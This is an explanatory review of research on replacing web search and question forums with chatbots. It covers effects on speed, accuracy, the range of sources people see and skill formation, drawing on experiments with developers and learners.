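# Chatbots in place of web search and question forums: effects on speed, range of approaches and skill

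## How people look things up, and what it means to lose a skill

An LLM assistant, or chatbot, is a program that answers questions or does tasks in conversation. It is built on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many people now ask chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine or post on a question forum, a public site where users answer each other's questions. The change may make work faster. It may also mean that people come across fewer ways of solving a problem, and that they lose skills, or never build them, because they no longer practice them when looking things up. Much of the evidence concerns software developers, who look things up often.

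### One error message, three routes

A developer adds a new library to her project, and the installer stops with a message she has never seen: two packages need different versions of a third.

If she uses a search engine, she first has to turn the message into a query by guessing which words matter and cutting those specific to her machine. She gets documentation, a bug report, some blog posts and a few old forum threads. One is out of date, and two others give conflicting advice, one to go back to an older version and the other to upgrade everything. She picks one fix, edits her own file to match and runs the installer again. A participant in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) did nearly this with a packaging fault. Because the participant already knew what sort of fault it was, they could improve the query, changing "resolve differences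 in version" to "compatibility", and they soon found a working fix on Stack Overflow, the main question forum for programmers.

If no existing thread fits, she can post a question, but she has to explain to strangers what she wanted, what she did and what happened, and then wait. They may tell her that she is asking the wrong thing, and often they would be right. *XYBench* (2026) is a test set that includes real forum questions based on a misconception. In the ones from Stack Exchange, the network of forums that includes Stack Overflow, a language model classified 59.2% of the askers as having committed to an unsuitable approach before they asked. Stack Overflow holds more than 24 million questions, 36 million answers and 91 million comments, according to *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025). The site's users now argue about whether LLMs have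 made it irrelevant.

With an assistant, she pastes in the whole message, perhaps with her configuration file, and within seconds has one explanation and a corrected file. Another participant in the debugging study spent a long time in the documentation without success, then asked Claude Sonnet about a syntax error and fixed it.

| Step | Web search | Question forum | LLM assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
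| Phrasing the query | Developer chooses and revises search terms | Developer writes up the problem for strangers | Developer pastes the message, with little editing |
| Choosing among sources | Developer, from a ranked list | Developer, with other users' votes as a guide | Assistant |
| Comparing answers | Developer, across pages | Developer, with other users' objections in view | Assistant, unless the developer asks for alternatives |
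| Adapting the code | Developer | Developer, sometimes an answerer | Assistant |
| Testing | Developer | Developer | Developer, or the assistant if it can run code |

Some direct evidence on the middle rows comes from outside programming. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search, with Google's AI summaries switched off, and to keep a diary of how they did it. Google users described browsing in 44% of their entries, judging a source's credibility in 31%, and checking a claim against another source in 19%. For ChatGPT users the figures were 9%, 0% and 3%. Only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished, and the researchers treat the counts as indicative rather than as measurements. Code also differs from nutrition because the developer can run the installer again, which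 exposes a fix that fails but not one that merely silences the error.

### What "losing a skill" can mean

In psychology, cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gave the standard definition, which covers both tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. The paper reviews what prompts people to offload and how it affects them afterwards. People weigh the effort of using an aid against the effort of doing without it, so they use an aid more when it is easier to use. Their decision also depends on how much they trust their own ability, which they may misjudge.

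Web search already let people offload the storage of facts. *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) found that people who expected future access to information remembered less of it and more about where to find it. A chatbot also lets them offload selecting, comparing and applying facts.

Writers use "over-reliance" in two senses. In research on how people take advice from machines, it usually means accepting output that is wrong. An example is a developer installing a package that the assistant made up. In research on learning, it means leaning on a tool so much that one's own ability suffers. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) that this can happen even when every answer is correct. For instance, a developer might get working fixes from the assistant for two years and still not be able to make sense of a version conflict.

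Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill through lack of practice. A person can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training, call this "never-skilling". They add "mis-skilling", in which a trainee develops a flawed competence that is mistaken for real competence.

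Many researchers use "deskilling" both for losing a skill and for failing to form one. Maier and colleagues apply the term to an experiment in which people practised fractions with an assistant and then took a test without it. This design can show that people benefited less from practice, but it can hardly show that they lost a skill they already had. To detect such a loss, a researcher has to measure skilled people before and after a period of using the tool. Detecting a failure to form a skill requires a comparison with similar learners who trained without the tool. Both kinds of study need to measure unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the assistant.

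### Why good work with a tool does not measure learning

Performance is what an observer can measure during practice, while learning is the lasting change that shows later or in a different setting. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed decades of experiments in which performance did not match learning. In a classic one from 1930, rats that found no food in a maze for ten days made as many errors as rats that never found any. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had been fed all along, which suggests they had already learned the maze even though their earlier performance had not shown it.

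People can also improve quickly during practice and retain little, which matters more for assistants. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes a 1979 experiment in which people learned to knock down small barriers in three different orders, with 18 tries at each. One group practised one order at a time and improved quickly. Another practised the three orders mixed at random and improved more slowly. Ten days later, on a test in random order, the first group seemed to have learned virtually nothing, and the mixed group did far better. Learners do not notice this. In a similar study with keystroke patterns, people who had practised one pattern at a time badly overestimated how they would do the next day.

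Bjork and Bjork explain these results with two quantities. Retrieval strength is how easily something comes to mind now, given the cues at hand. Storage strength is how firmly it is connected to what else a person knows. Performance at any moment depends only on retrieval strength, while storage strength slows forgetting and speeds relearning. Practice that raises retrieval strength fastest often does little to raise storage strength.

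An assistant also makes a developer's skill harder to measure, because the corrected file is the work of both and a score for the file can't separate their contributions. If she closes twice as many bug reports as last year, she has produced more, but she may have learned either more or less than she did last year.

### The case for expecting harm

Bjork and Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow practice down but make learning last: varying the task, mixing topics, spacing sessions out, and testing oneself instead of rereading. In one experiment, people learned formulas for the volumes of solids. A week later, those who had studied the formulas mixed together solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had studied them one by one.

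The finding most closely related to looking things up is the generation effect, which is that people remember an answer better if they produce it than if someone gives it to them. Bjork and Bjork write that if you look up something you could have worked out, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity."

That was in 2011, and it counts against search engines and forums too. A developer who copies the top answer from Stack Overflow skips the thinking as thoroughly as one who copies from a chatbot. But search engines and forums leave more for her to work out, because she still has to word the problem, weigh conflicting advice and fit a stranger's code to her own. It is an open question whether this work teaches her much about software, since some of it is only practice at reading search results.

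In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of pictures between two windows on a tablet, with only one window visible at a time. Half of the students had to wait two seconds whenever they reopened the original. They looked back less and relied more on memory than the others. They did worse at the copying task but remembered the arrangements more accurately in a surprise test afterwards.

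When a person turns to the tool also matters. Giebl (2023), in *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool*, found that people who tried to answer a question before googling it better remembered what they then found. Trying can help even when the answer is wrong. In an earlier experiment that Giebl describes, people studied some word pairs, such as "whale" and "mammal", for 13 seconds. For other pairs, they spent 8 seconds guessing the second word and then saw the answer for only 5 seconds. They recalled more of the pairs they had guessed at, although most of their guesses were wrong.

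In educational research, Nelson-Le Gall (1985) argued in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* that asking for help is often a way of learning, though early theorists had seen it as a mark of dependence. The literature that followed her work separates instrumental help, which gives a person enough to carry on alone, from executive help, which provides the solution. "Why do these two packages need different versions?" is a request for instrumental help. "Write me a file that installs" is a request for executive help, or direct-answer use. A developer can make either request to the same chatbot, and a deadline is a good reason to make the second. The prediction of harm therefore applies mainly to people who habitually ask for executive help.

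### The case against

Grinschgl and colleagues ran two further experiments, and the results of the last were less pessimistic than those of the first. They forced some students to offload as much as possible but told them that a memory test was coming. Those students avoided almost all of the memory loss. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from not intending to learn, and a developer who reads the assistant's fix to understand it may learn a good deal.

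Offloading can also free attention for another task. In a 2023 study, *Mutual interplay between cognitive offloading and secondary task performance*, Grinschgl and colleagues had students do a similar copying task while listening to a stream of letters and pressing a pedal whenever a letter matched the one two places back. As a group, students who could look back at the pattern without a delay, and so offloaded more, caught the matches more accurately. Individual students who offloaded more were not detectably better at the letter task, but the study was too small to show much about individuals.

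*Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) reports a newer result that sets a limit on this. In seven experiments, 892 students took screenshots of some artworks and only looked at others. They remembered the art worse when they took screenshots, and did not consistently benefit on any of four other measures. Most of the students were not trying to memorise anything, so the comparison with deliberate offloading is loose. Still, people have to use their spare attention to benefit from it. An hour saved on a version conflict helps the developer if she spends it on designing her program.

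Some difficulties are a waste of time. Bjork and Bjork say that a difficulty stops being desirable when the learner lacks the background to respond to it. For example, a beginner can spend an afternoon on a packaging error, learn nothing useful, and come to dread packaging.

Optimists most often cite the calculator as a precedent. In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reviewed five decades of research on calculators in schools, including four meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others), and found no general erosion of skill. Average effects on mathematical learning were small to moderate and mostly positive. Even pupils who practised with calculators and sat exams without them did no worse than others. But Voinea and colleagues doubt that this result applies to language models. A pupil with a calculator must still decide what to calculate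 and what the result means, whereas a language model can do all the reasoning, from framing the problem to interpreting the answer.

Some skills can lapse without much loss. Few engineers now need a slide rule or a table of logarithms, and perhaps few developers will need to resolve version conflicts by hand. The case for letting a skill lapse is strong when the tool is always available and its mistakes are easy to spot, but weaker when people need the skill to catch the tool's errors or take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this predicament the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

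### Reading the numbers

Researchers often report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores) within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In the nutrition study, the Google group averaged 12.86 points on the final test and the ChatGPT group 11.62, a gap of 1.24. The standard deviation was about 2.25, so d is about 0.55. With 35 people, that estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.2, which includes both a slight advantage for ChatGPT and a very large one for Google.

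The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the odds ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures. On one question in the same test, 8 of 14 ChatGPT users were right (odds of 1.33), as were 20 of 21 Google users (odds of 20), which gives an odds ratio of 0.07. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages behind them (here 57% and 95%), and their practical meaning depends on the starting rate. Maier and colleagues report that giving learners feedback on their own use of the assistant reduced requests for complete answers, with an odds ratio of 0.47. That would mean a drop to about 32% if learners would otherwise have asked for the answer 50% of the time, or to about 5% if they would have asked 10% of the time.

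A natural experiment uses an outside event, such as a ban or a product launch, in place of random assignment. If one country blocks a chatbot for a month and its neighbour does not, a researcher can compare how developers' output changed in each. The comparison assumes that output would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the block. Nobody can check this directly, although similar trends before the block make it easier to believe. The comparison also measures the effect of access to the chatbot, which is smaller than the effect of using it if many people get round the block or never used the chatbot.

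### Speed, range and skill

The question about speed is whether people reach a correct result sooner with an assistant than with a search engine or a forum. Comparing people who use an assistant with people who have no help doesn't answer it, and neither does measuring the time to a first answer if that answer is wrong.

Replacing web search and question forums with chatbots may cause narrowing, meaning that people see fewer or less varied sources, methods or answers. Studies need to measure this for both individuals and groups, because each developer might see more options than before while the group as a whole sees fewer, if everyone is shown the same ones.

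The effect on skill can be measured by how well people perform unassisted after a period of using a chatbot, compared with similar people who spent that period searching the web and asking on forums. The effect may depend on whether the person is a student who has never resolved a version conflict or a professional who has resolved hundreds, and on whether the test comes the same afternoon or a month later.

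## Experiments on speed and accuracy: chatbot against search engine or forum

Few experiments have compared a chatbot directly with a search engine on both speed and accuracy. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025) reports the most thorough one. In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to imagine that they ran a delivery service and to pick the better SUV in each of five pairs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space relative to its length, so each pair had a correct answer.

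Each person was randomly given either a search engine that returned links from Microsoft's Bing or a tool that passed the query to GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, and displayed its answer without sources. The GPT-3.5 tool had no memory of earlier queries, which made it more like a search engine. GPT-3.5 was usually right about the first four pairs. The researchers chose the fifth because the model tended to get it wrong. It often gave the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, as the task required.

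| Average result | Bing search | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per pair | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per pair | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Cars, measurements and sums in one query (out of 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct on the four ordinary pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the 4Runner pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

People using the model took half as long as those using Bing and were no less accurate on ordinary pairs. Most of them typed the whole comparison as one question. Bing users asked about less at a time and read the pages they found, but they needed fewer queries than the researchers had expected because Bing often led them to ready-made comparison pages.

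On the 4Runner question, people with the model did no better than chance. Of the 51 people who used GPT-3.5, 27 got a wrong answer and all 27 accepted it, which is over-reliance in the sense of accepting wrong output. None of them rephrased the question or looked up one of the measurements separately. Wording made a difference among those who asked only once. Most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's own question, while those who got a right one had tended to reword it. All 11 people who split the problem into four or more queries chose correctly. Afterwards, both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, so the people who got wrong answers from the model seem not to have noticed.

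How much this matters depends on how often the model errs. Based on the averages in the table, the two tools would be equally accurate overall if about 6% of questions were like the 4Runner one. With a higher share, search would be more accurate, though still slower. The 6% figure is uncertain because it depends on the model's three-point lead on ordinary pairs, which may be due to chance.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to warn people when the model was likely to be wrong. They gave 120 people an older model, GPT-3, because its output included the probability assigned to each piece of text. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red, a second group also saw the other measurements in green, and a third saw plain text. On the pair where the model was likely to be wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those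 who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

The improvement came largely from people asking again, which took them longer. The set-up favoured asking again, because the researchers had fed the model correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult pair. Anyone who asked a second time was therefore likely to get a correct answer. Outside the laboratory, a second query may well return the same mistake. The researchers also warn that a model's probabilities are not always a good guide to whether it is right.

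Search engines can also be less accurate than chatbots. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, by the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, reports an experiment in which 1,503 Americans chose the best of three smartphones or theme parks, according to set criteria, with either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool. ChatGPT users finished sooner and were more often right. The accuracy gap was widest on theme parks, where the facts were harder to find. There, 59% of ChatGPT users chose correctly, against 39% of Google users. Guessing would have been right about 33% of the time, so many Google users can't have found what they needed. The institute's summary gives neither the times nor the version of ChatGPT.

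In both studies, people using the chatbot did little checking. In the Nuremberg study, 12% of ChatGPT users visited an outside website, compared with 73% of Google users. The accuracy results differ mainly because the questions did. Spatharioti and colleagues deliberately included a question that the model got wrong, while the Nuremberg study included a task about theme parks that Google users did badly on. Neither study shows how often a chatbot misleads people on their own questions.

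### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 studies published up to December 2024. The most commonly reported benefit was less searching online, but much of the evidence for it comes from developers' own accounts, and only 12 of the studies measured how long tasks took.

Only a few of the studies are experiments comparing an assistant with a forum or web search. In one, 44 people used either ChatGPT (the review lists the model as GPT-3) or Stack Overflow to solve algorithm problems, use a library and debug code. The ChatGPT group wrote better code for the algorithm and library tasks, but the Stack Overflow group did better at debugging. The difference in time was not statistically significant.

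That last result is weak evidence, because an experiment with 22 people in each group has a good chance of detecting only a large difference, with a Cohen's d of about 0.85. ChatGPT could have saved a useful amount of time without the experiment detecting it. The debugging result is easier to believe, since someone else has often had the same odd error and posted the fix, whereas an early chatbot had to work from the description alone.

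In another experiment, people using a plugin that explained unfamiliar code with a language model completed significantly more of their tasks than people who searched the web. In a third experiment, 24 people worked with web search, GitHub Copilot (which suggests code as the programmer types) and ChatGPT running GPT-3.5. They were more productive with either AI tool than with web search, on measures that included efficiency and satisfaction.

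A plugin for the PyCharm code editor, meant to save developers from having to visit Stack Overflow, made no significant difference to time or correctness. Mohamed and colleagues place the study among four that came out before ChatGPT and relied on earlier techniques. The result is therefore weak evidence about chatbots, though it is sometimes counted against assistants.

Results on effort are mixed too. Students who used Google's Bard in a programming exam reported less mental effort than those who used ordinary search engines. In another experiment, students using ChatGPT with GPT-4 reported about the same workload as those using a web browser, but more frustration.

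The evidence that chatbots were faster than forums for programmers in 2023 and 2024 is rather thin. They probably were faster for writing a short routine or understanding unfamiliar code. In the one direct test of debugging, the forum did better on quality, and there was no clear difference in time.

### How close the answers come to a forum's

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, compared chatbots' answers with Stack Overflow answers, without involving users. They put 768 Stack Overflow questions, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after, once each to GPT-3.5 and to a small version of Meta's Llama 2. They converted each reply, and the answer that the person asking had accepted, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They then calculated how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 as a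 perfect match. The average was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.62 for Llama 2.

These scores measure similarity, not correctness. One user wanted a list of the keys in a Java table whose values were empty. Llama 2's code scored 0.89 but was wrong, because it returned the empty values instead of the keys. Another user asked how to export a fillable form from Microsoft's Power BI. GPT-3.5 correctly replied that this was impossible and suggested alternatives, but its answer scored only 0.10.

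Da Silva also graded a sample by hand and found that about 44% of the replies had little in common with the accepted answer. When the researchers used the models as graders, the figure was 22% with GPT-3.5 and 7% with Llama 2. The models' grades agreed poorly with the human grades and with each other. A question can have several good answers, so none of these figures is an error rate.

Questions about frameworks and libraries made up the largest share of the low-scoring replies, 40% for GPT-3.5 and 35% for Llama 2. The models did worst on little-used features and on conventions that developers know but seldom write down. They also did worse when a question relied on a link, which neither model could open, or included code without an error message or the expected output.

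In one case, a user couldn't log out of a web application because one part ran at "localhost" and the other at "127.0.0.1", two names for the same machine that the browser treated as different sites. The models gave general advice about checking the set-up. The answer to the version conflict in the previous section also depends on what else is on the developer's machine, so pasting in the whole message and the configuration file is important. Current assistants can open links, and coding agents (programs that use a model to edit files and run commands on their own) can look through the project, so these limitations are smaller than they were.

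### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers are poor judges of whether an assistant saves them time. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

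When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI wasn't allowed, they could still use search engines, so the trial comes fairly close to comparing an assistant with the older ways of looking things up.

The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had forecast a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

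Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information when they used AI, and were idle for somewhat more of it. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, about 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to what the AI wrote. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether people were accepting slower work because it was easier.

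The slowdown was greater on tasks that the developers knew well. Someone with five years on a project has little to look up, and much of what she knows isn't in any file the assistant could read. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found a speedup at Google, where 96 engineers did one assigned task with or without three AI features. Those with AI were about 21% faster, although the confidence interval was wide. The two studies also used different tools, but their results are compatible if AI helps more with a self-contained task than with a project the developer already knows well.

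METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems the trial had run into by February 2026. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. For the same reason, between 30% and 50% of participants chose not to submit some of their tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

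METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the second, so both include no effect. METR thinks the true saving was larger, because the trial probably missed the people and tasks that gained most. It would be wrong to cite the 19% slowdown as a measure of present-day tools, but these figures don't establish how large the speed-up has become.

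Other methods give much larger estimates. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, perhaps because AI leads them to take on quick but unimportant tasks. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. A separate METR (2026) analysis of seven employees' sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, estimated that tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. The analyst treats this as a soft upper limit on the benefit, since people would not have done all of those tasks by hand.

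Because some people refuse to work without AI, an experiment can instead give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. The pilot can't show how either model compares with no AI, but it suggests that the choice of model can nearly double a person's speed. That is a good reason not to apply results from 2023 or early 2025 to today's assistants.

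The comparisons with search engines and Stack Overflow need repeating with current models, because the models they name date from 2024 or earlier. The newer trials compare coding agents with work without AI, or one model with another. A current assistant would probably answer correctly about the 4Runner. It is harder to guess whether users would notice the rarer mistakes that remain, because people who seldom find errors in a tool's answers have less reason to check them.

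### What decides the time saved

An assistant saves the most time when the job is mostly finding and combining information, as it was with the cars. It saves less, or nothing, when the person already knows the material, as the open-source developers did.

Whether a chatbot saves time also depends on how often its answer is wrong and how long it takes to find out. Suppose a developer with a version conflict would need 20 minutes to find and test a fix through web search. Asking the chatbot takes her 2 minutes, testing its fix takes 3, and recovering from a bad one takes 30. On average, she saves time if the chatbot is wrong less than half the time. If it has rewritten several files and she needs 12 minutes instead of 3 to check them, it has to be right more than four times in five to save her time.

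Checking may therefore become the larger share of the work as assistants produce more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that coding agents made developers more productive at coding, but that only part of this gain reached the firms' output. Code reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes, so colleagues' extra reviewing offset some of the time developers saved.

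This work is still necessary, even with better models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

The developer's sum also leaves out any mistake she doesn't catch. The 27 people who accepted a wrong answer about the 4Runner spent no extra time on it, so a researcher who measured only time would have counted them as successes.

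## Experiments on what people learn from a chatbot and from web search

People who get an answer sooner may understand less of it. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this question, with seven experiments run online or in a laboratory and 10,462 participants in total.

In most of the experiments, participants learned about an everyday topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either an LLM such as ChatGPT or the ordinary links from a Google search, and let them continue for as long as they liked. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the LLM users spent less time learning and thought they had learned fewer new things. They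 also put less thought and time into their advice and felt less ownership of it. The advice was shorter, less factual and more similar from person to person.

In an experiment described by the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing which tool the writer had used. They found the LLM users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

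### The same facts as a summary or as links

Melumad and Yun attribute these differences to the form in which an LLM delivers information. Someone with a page of links has to open them, interpret each source and combine what they find, whereas an LLM provides information that is already combined. Yang, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Easy Come, Easy Go?*, likewise describe a trade-off between efficiency and depth of processing when chatbots give instant answers. This explanation is consistent with the generation effect. But LLM users might write thinner advice for other reasons, and Melumad and Yun designed several of the experiments to rule these out.

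An LLM might give people fewer or less varied facts, so an experiment with 1,979 people gave everyone the same gardening information in response to a single query. Some saw it as a series of linked websites and others as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. Those who saw the summary still came away with shallower knowledge, by Melumad and Yun's measures. This is the most informative of the controls because neither the model's mistakes nor gaps in its coverage can explain the result. However, participants couldn't reword their query or ask a follow-up question, so the experiment leaves out most of what people do with either tool.

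People may also use the two products differently, for instance by going to Google for research and to ChatGPT for quick answers. Another experiment therefore had everyone use Google, this time to learn about leading a healthier life. One group saw the standard results and the other saw AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. The pattern was the same, so it is also relevant to people who have never chosen to use a chatbot.

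Another experiment tested a possible remedy by giving participants a specialised version of GPT that provided live web links alongside its summaries. Melumad writes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that once people had the summary, they were not motivated to dig into the original sources, and they still learned less deeply than people who used standard Google. Developers may well also leave documentation unopened when an assistant cites it.

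The abstract and Melumad's article give the direction of each difference but not its size, and with so many participants, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. The first experiment had 1,104 people. If half used each tool, a very small difference, a Cohen's d of about 0.12, would have been enough for significance. The repeated results make it likely that the difference in the advice is real, but they don't show that it would matter much to the person receiving it.

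People who give less detailed advice also may not know less about the subject. How much a person writes depends on what she knows, how hard she tries and what she thinks good advice looks like. Someone who has just read a neat summary may write one herself, even if she could answer many more questions about gardening. Melumad and Yun conclude that LLMs may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things, according to infoDOCKET. However, their participants did no gardening and only wrote about it.

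Hedrih points out that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People who mainly want to finish can more easily cut corners when the tool gives them an answer that looks complete. Hedrih also notes that the first experiments used a hypothetical friend, although later ones found the same pattern with topics that mattered to the participants personally. The later results help answer the objection about the hypothetical friend, but not the one about pay.

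Participants also gave their advice straight after the search, so it measures performance rather than learning, in Soderstrom and Bjork's terms. The gap might be wider a week later if the extra work of searching is a desirable difficulty, or it might close if people forget most of what they read about vegetables either way.

### What people do while they learn

The diaries from Mittal and colleagues' nutrition experiment show in more detail how people's behaviour changes. Each morning for eight days, participants received a subtopic, such as planning meals for a fitness goal or eating well while travelling, and spent at least ten minutes on it. The researchers sorted the diary entries using Ellis, Cox and Hall's 1993 model, which divides information seeking into eight kinds of behaviour.

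| Ellis's stage | What the entry described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | A narrow or personal first query | 32 (33%) | 5 (4%) |
| Chaining | Following up a lead on one's own initiative | 36 (37%) | 39 (28%) |
| Browsing | Looking around without a specific need | 9 (9%) | 62 (44%) |
| Differentiating | Choosing information by the source's credibility | 0 | 43 (31%) |
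| Monitoring | Going back regularly to a particular source | 0 | 26 (19%) |
| Extracting | Taking away facts or principles | 65 (66%) | 136 (97%) |
| Extracting | Taking away a finished item, such as a meal plan | 46 (47%) | 9 (6%) |
| Verifying | Checking against another source | 3 (3%) | 27 (19%) |
| Ending | Finishing dissatisfied | 12 (12%) | 15 (11%) |

The narrow first queries were often sensible. One ChatGPT user gave their rough height, weight and activity level, asked how much of each nutrient to eat, and got an answer that fitted them. A Google user searched for the amounts recommended for a balanced meal and learned a rule that also applies to other people. ChatGPT sometimes narrowed the topic without being asked, using earlier conversations to tailor its reply to a general question.

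ChatGPT also tended to supply ready-made material. When one participant asked about the right amounts of nutrients, it produced a meal plan and offered a grocery list. The participant had always found planning overwhelming and intended to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the study.

The counts overstate the amount of evidence. The 98 ChatGPT entries came from 14 people and the 140 Google entries from 21, so one person's habit could appear seven times. Two of the three ChatGPT entries about checking another source came from the same person. Some of the differences also come from the tools themselves, since a chatbot's answer doesn't include a list of websites to browse or return to. The diaries are good evidence that people stopped comparing sources, but they don't measure how much less people learned as a result.

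Chatbot users can be active in how they ask questions. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, had 20 students at Bentley University in the United States study how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. Their messages to ChatGPT were longer than their Google queries, averaging 10.5 words compared with 5.3, and used more varied vocabulary. Students also asked ChatGPT to elaborate or to rework an earlier answer, which nobody tried with Google. Divekar and colleagues think the students were putting effort into identifying what they didn't know and asking for it precisely.

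Some of the students who wrote long and varied prompts may have been thinking harder. But in one of the examples, a student asked ChatGPT to put everything it had said into "one flowing, cohesive essay". That prompt is also long and varied, yet it delegates the work that is supposed to teach the student something. Counting words can't distinguish a student who is thinking harder from one who is giving more detailed orders.

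Web search does not always lead to good study habits either. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (Guan and Wang, 2025) reports a pilot in which five students used both Bing and Bing Copilot, which combines search with a chatbot. With Bing they grouped and labelled the information they collected, while with Copilot they mostly highlighted the useful parts and dropped the rest. But when using Bing, some browsed so widely that they never settled on a focus, and others focused early and saw fewer points of view. Five students are too few to show how common these habits are.

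In a much-discussed experiment, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical signals from the brains of people writing essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Divekar and colleagues summarise the result as "cognitive debt", meaning that people using ChatGPT were less mentally engaged than those using search, which could lead to poorer memory. This is weak evidence about learning from a chatbot, because brain activity during a task can reflect how much effort the task takes, and writing an essay with ChatGPT probably takes less effort than writing one from search results. The participants also used the tool to write, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants used it to find things out and then wrote the advice themselves.

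*More polished, not necessarily more learned*, an article on LLMs in higher education, describes an experiment in which people researched a topic with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported less cognitive load, but the search engine users appeared to engage with the research in more depth.

### What people know afterwards

Mittal and colleagues tested their participants at the end of the eight days with nine multiple-choice questions and four open ones. Some questions involved recalling facts, and others involved judging or writing a meal plan. The Google group scored 1.24 points higher on average, but this overall difference was not statistically significant. The researchers report a p-value of 0.069, which is the probability of getting a gap at least that large if the tools made no difference. The figure fits a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in Google's favour.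 A two-sided test, which is more usual, would give about 0.14.

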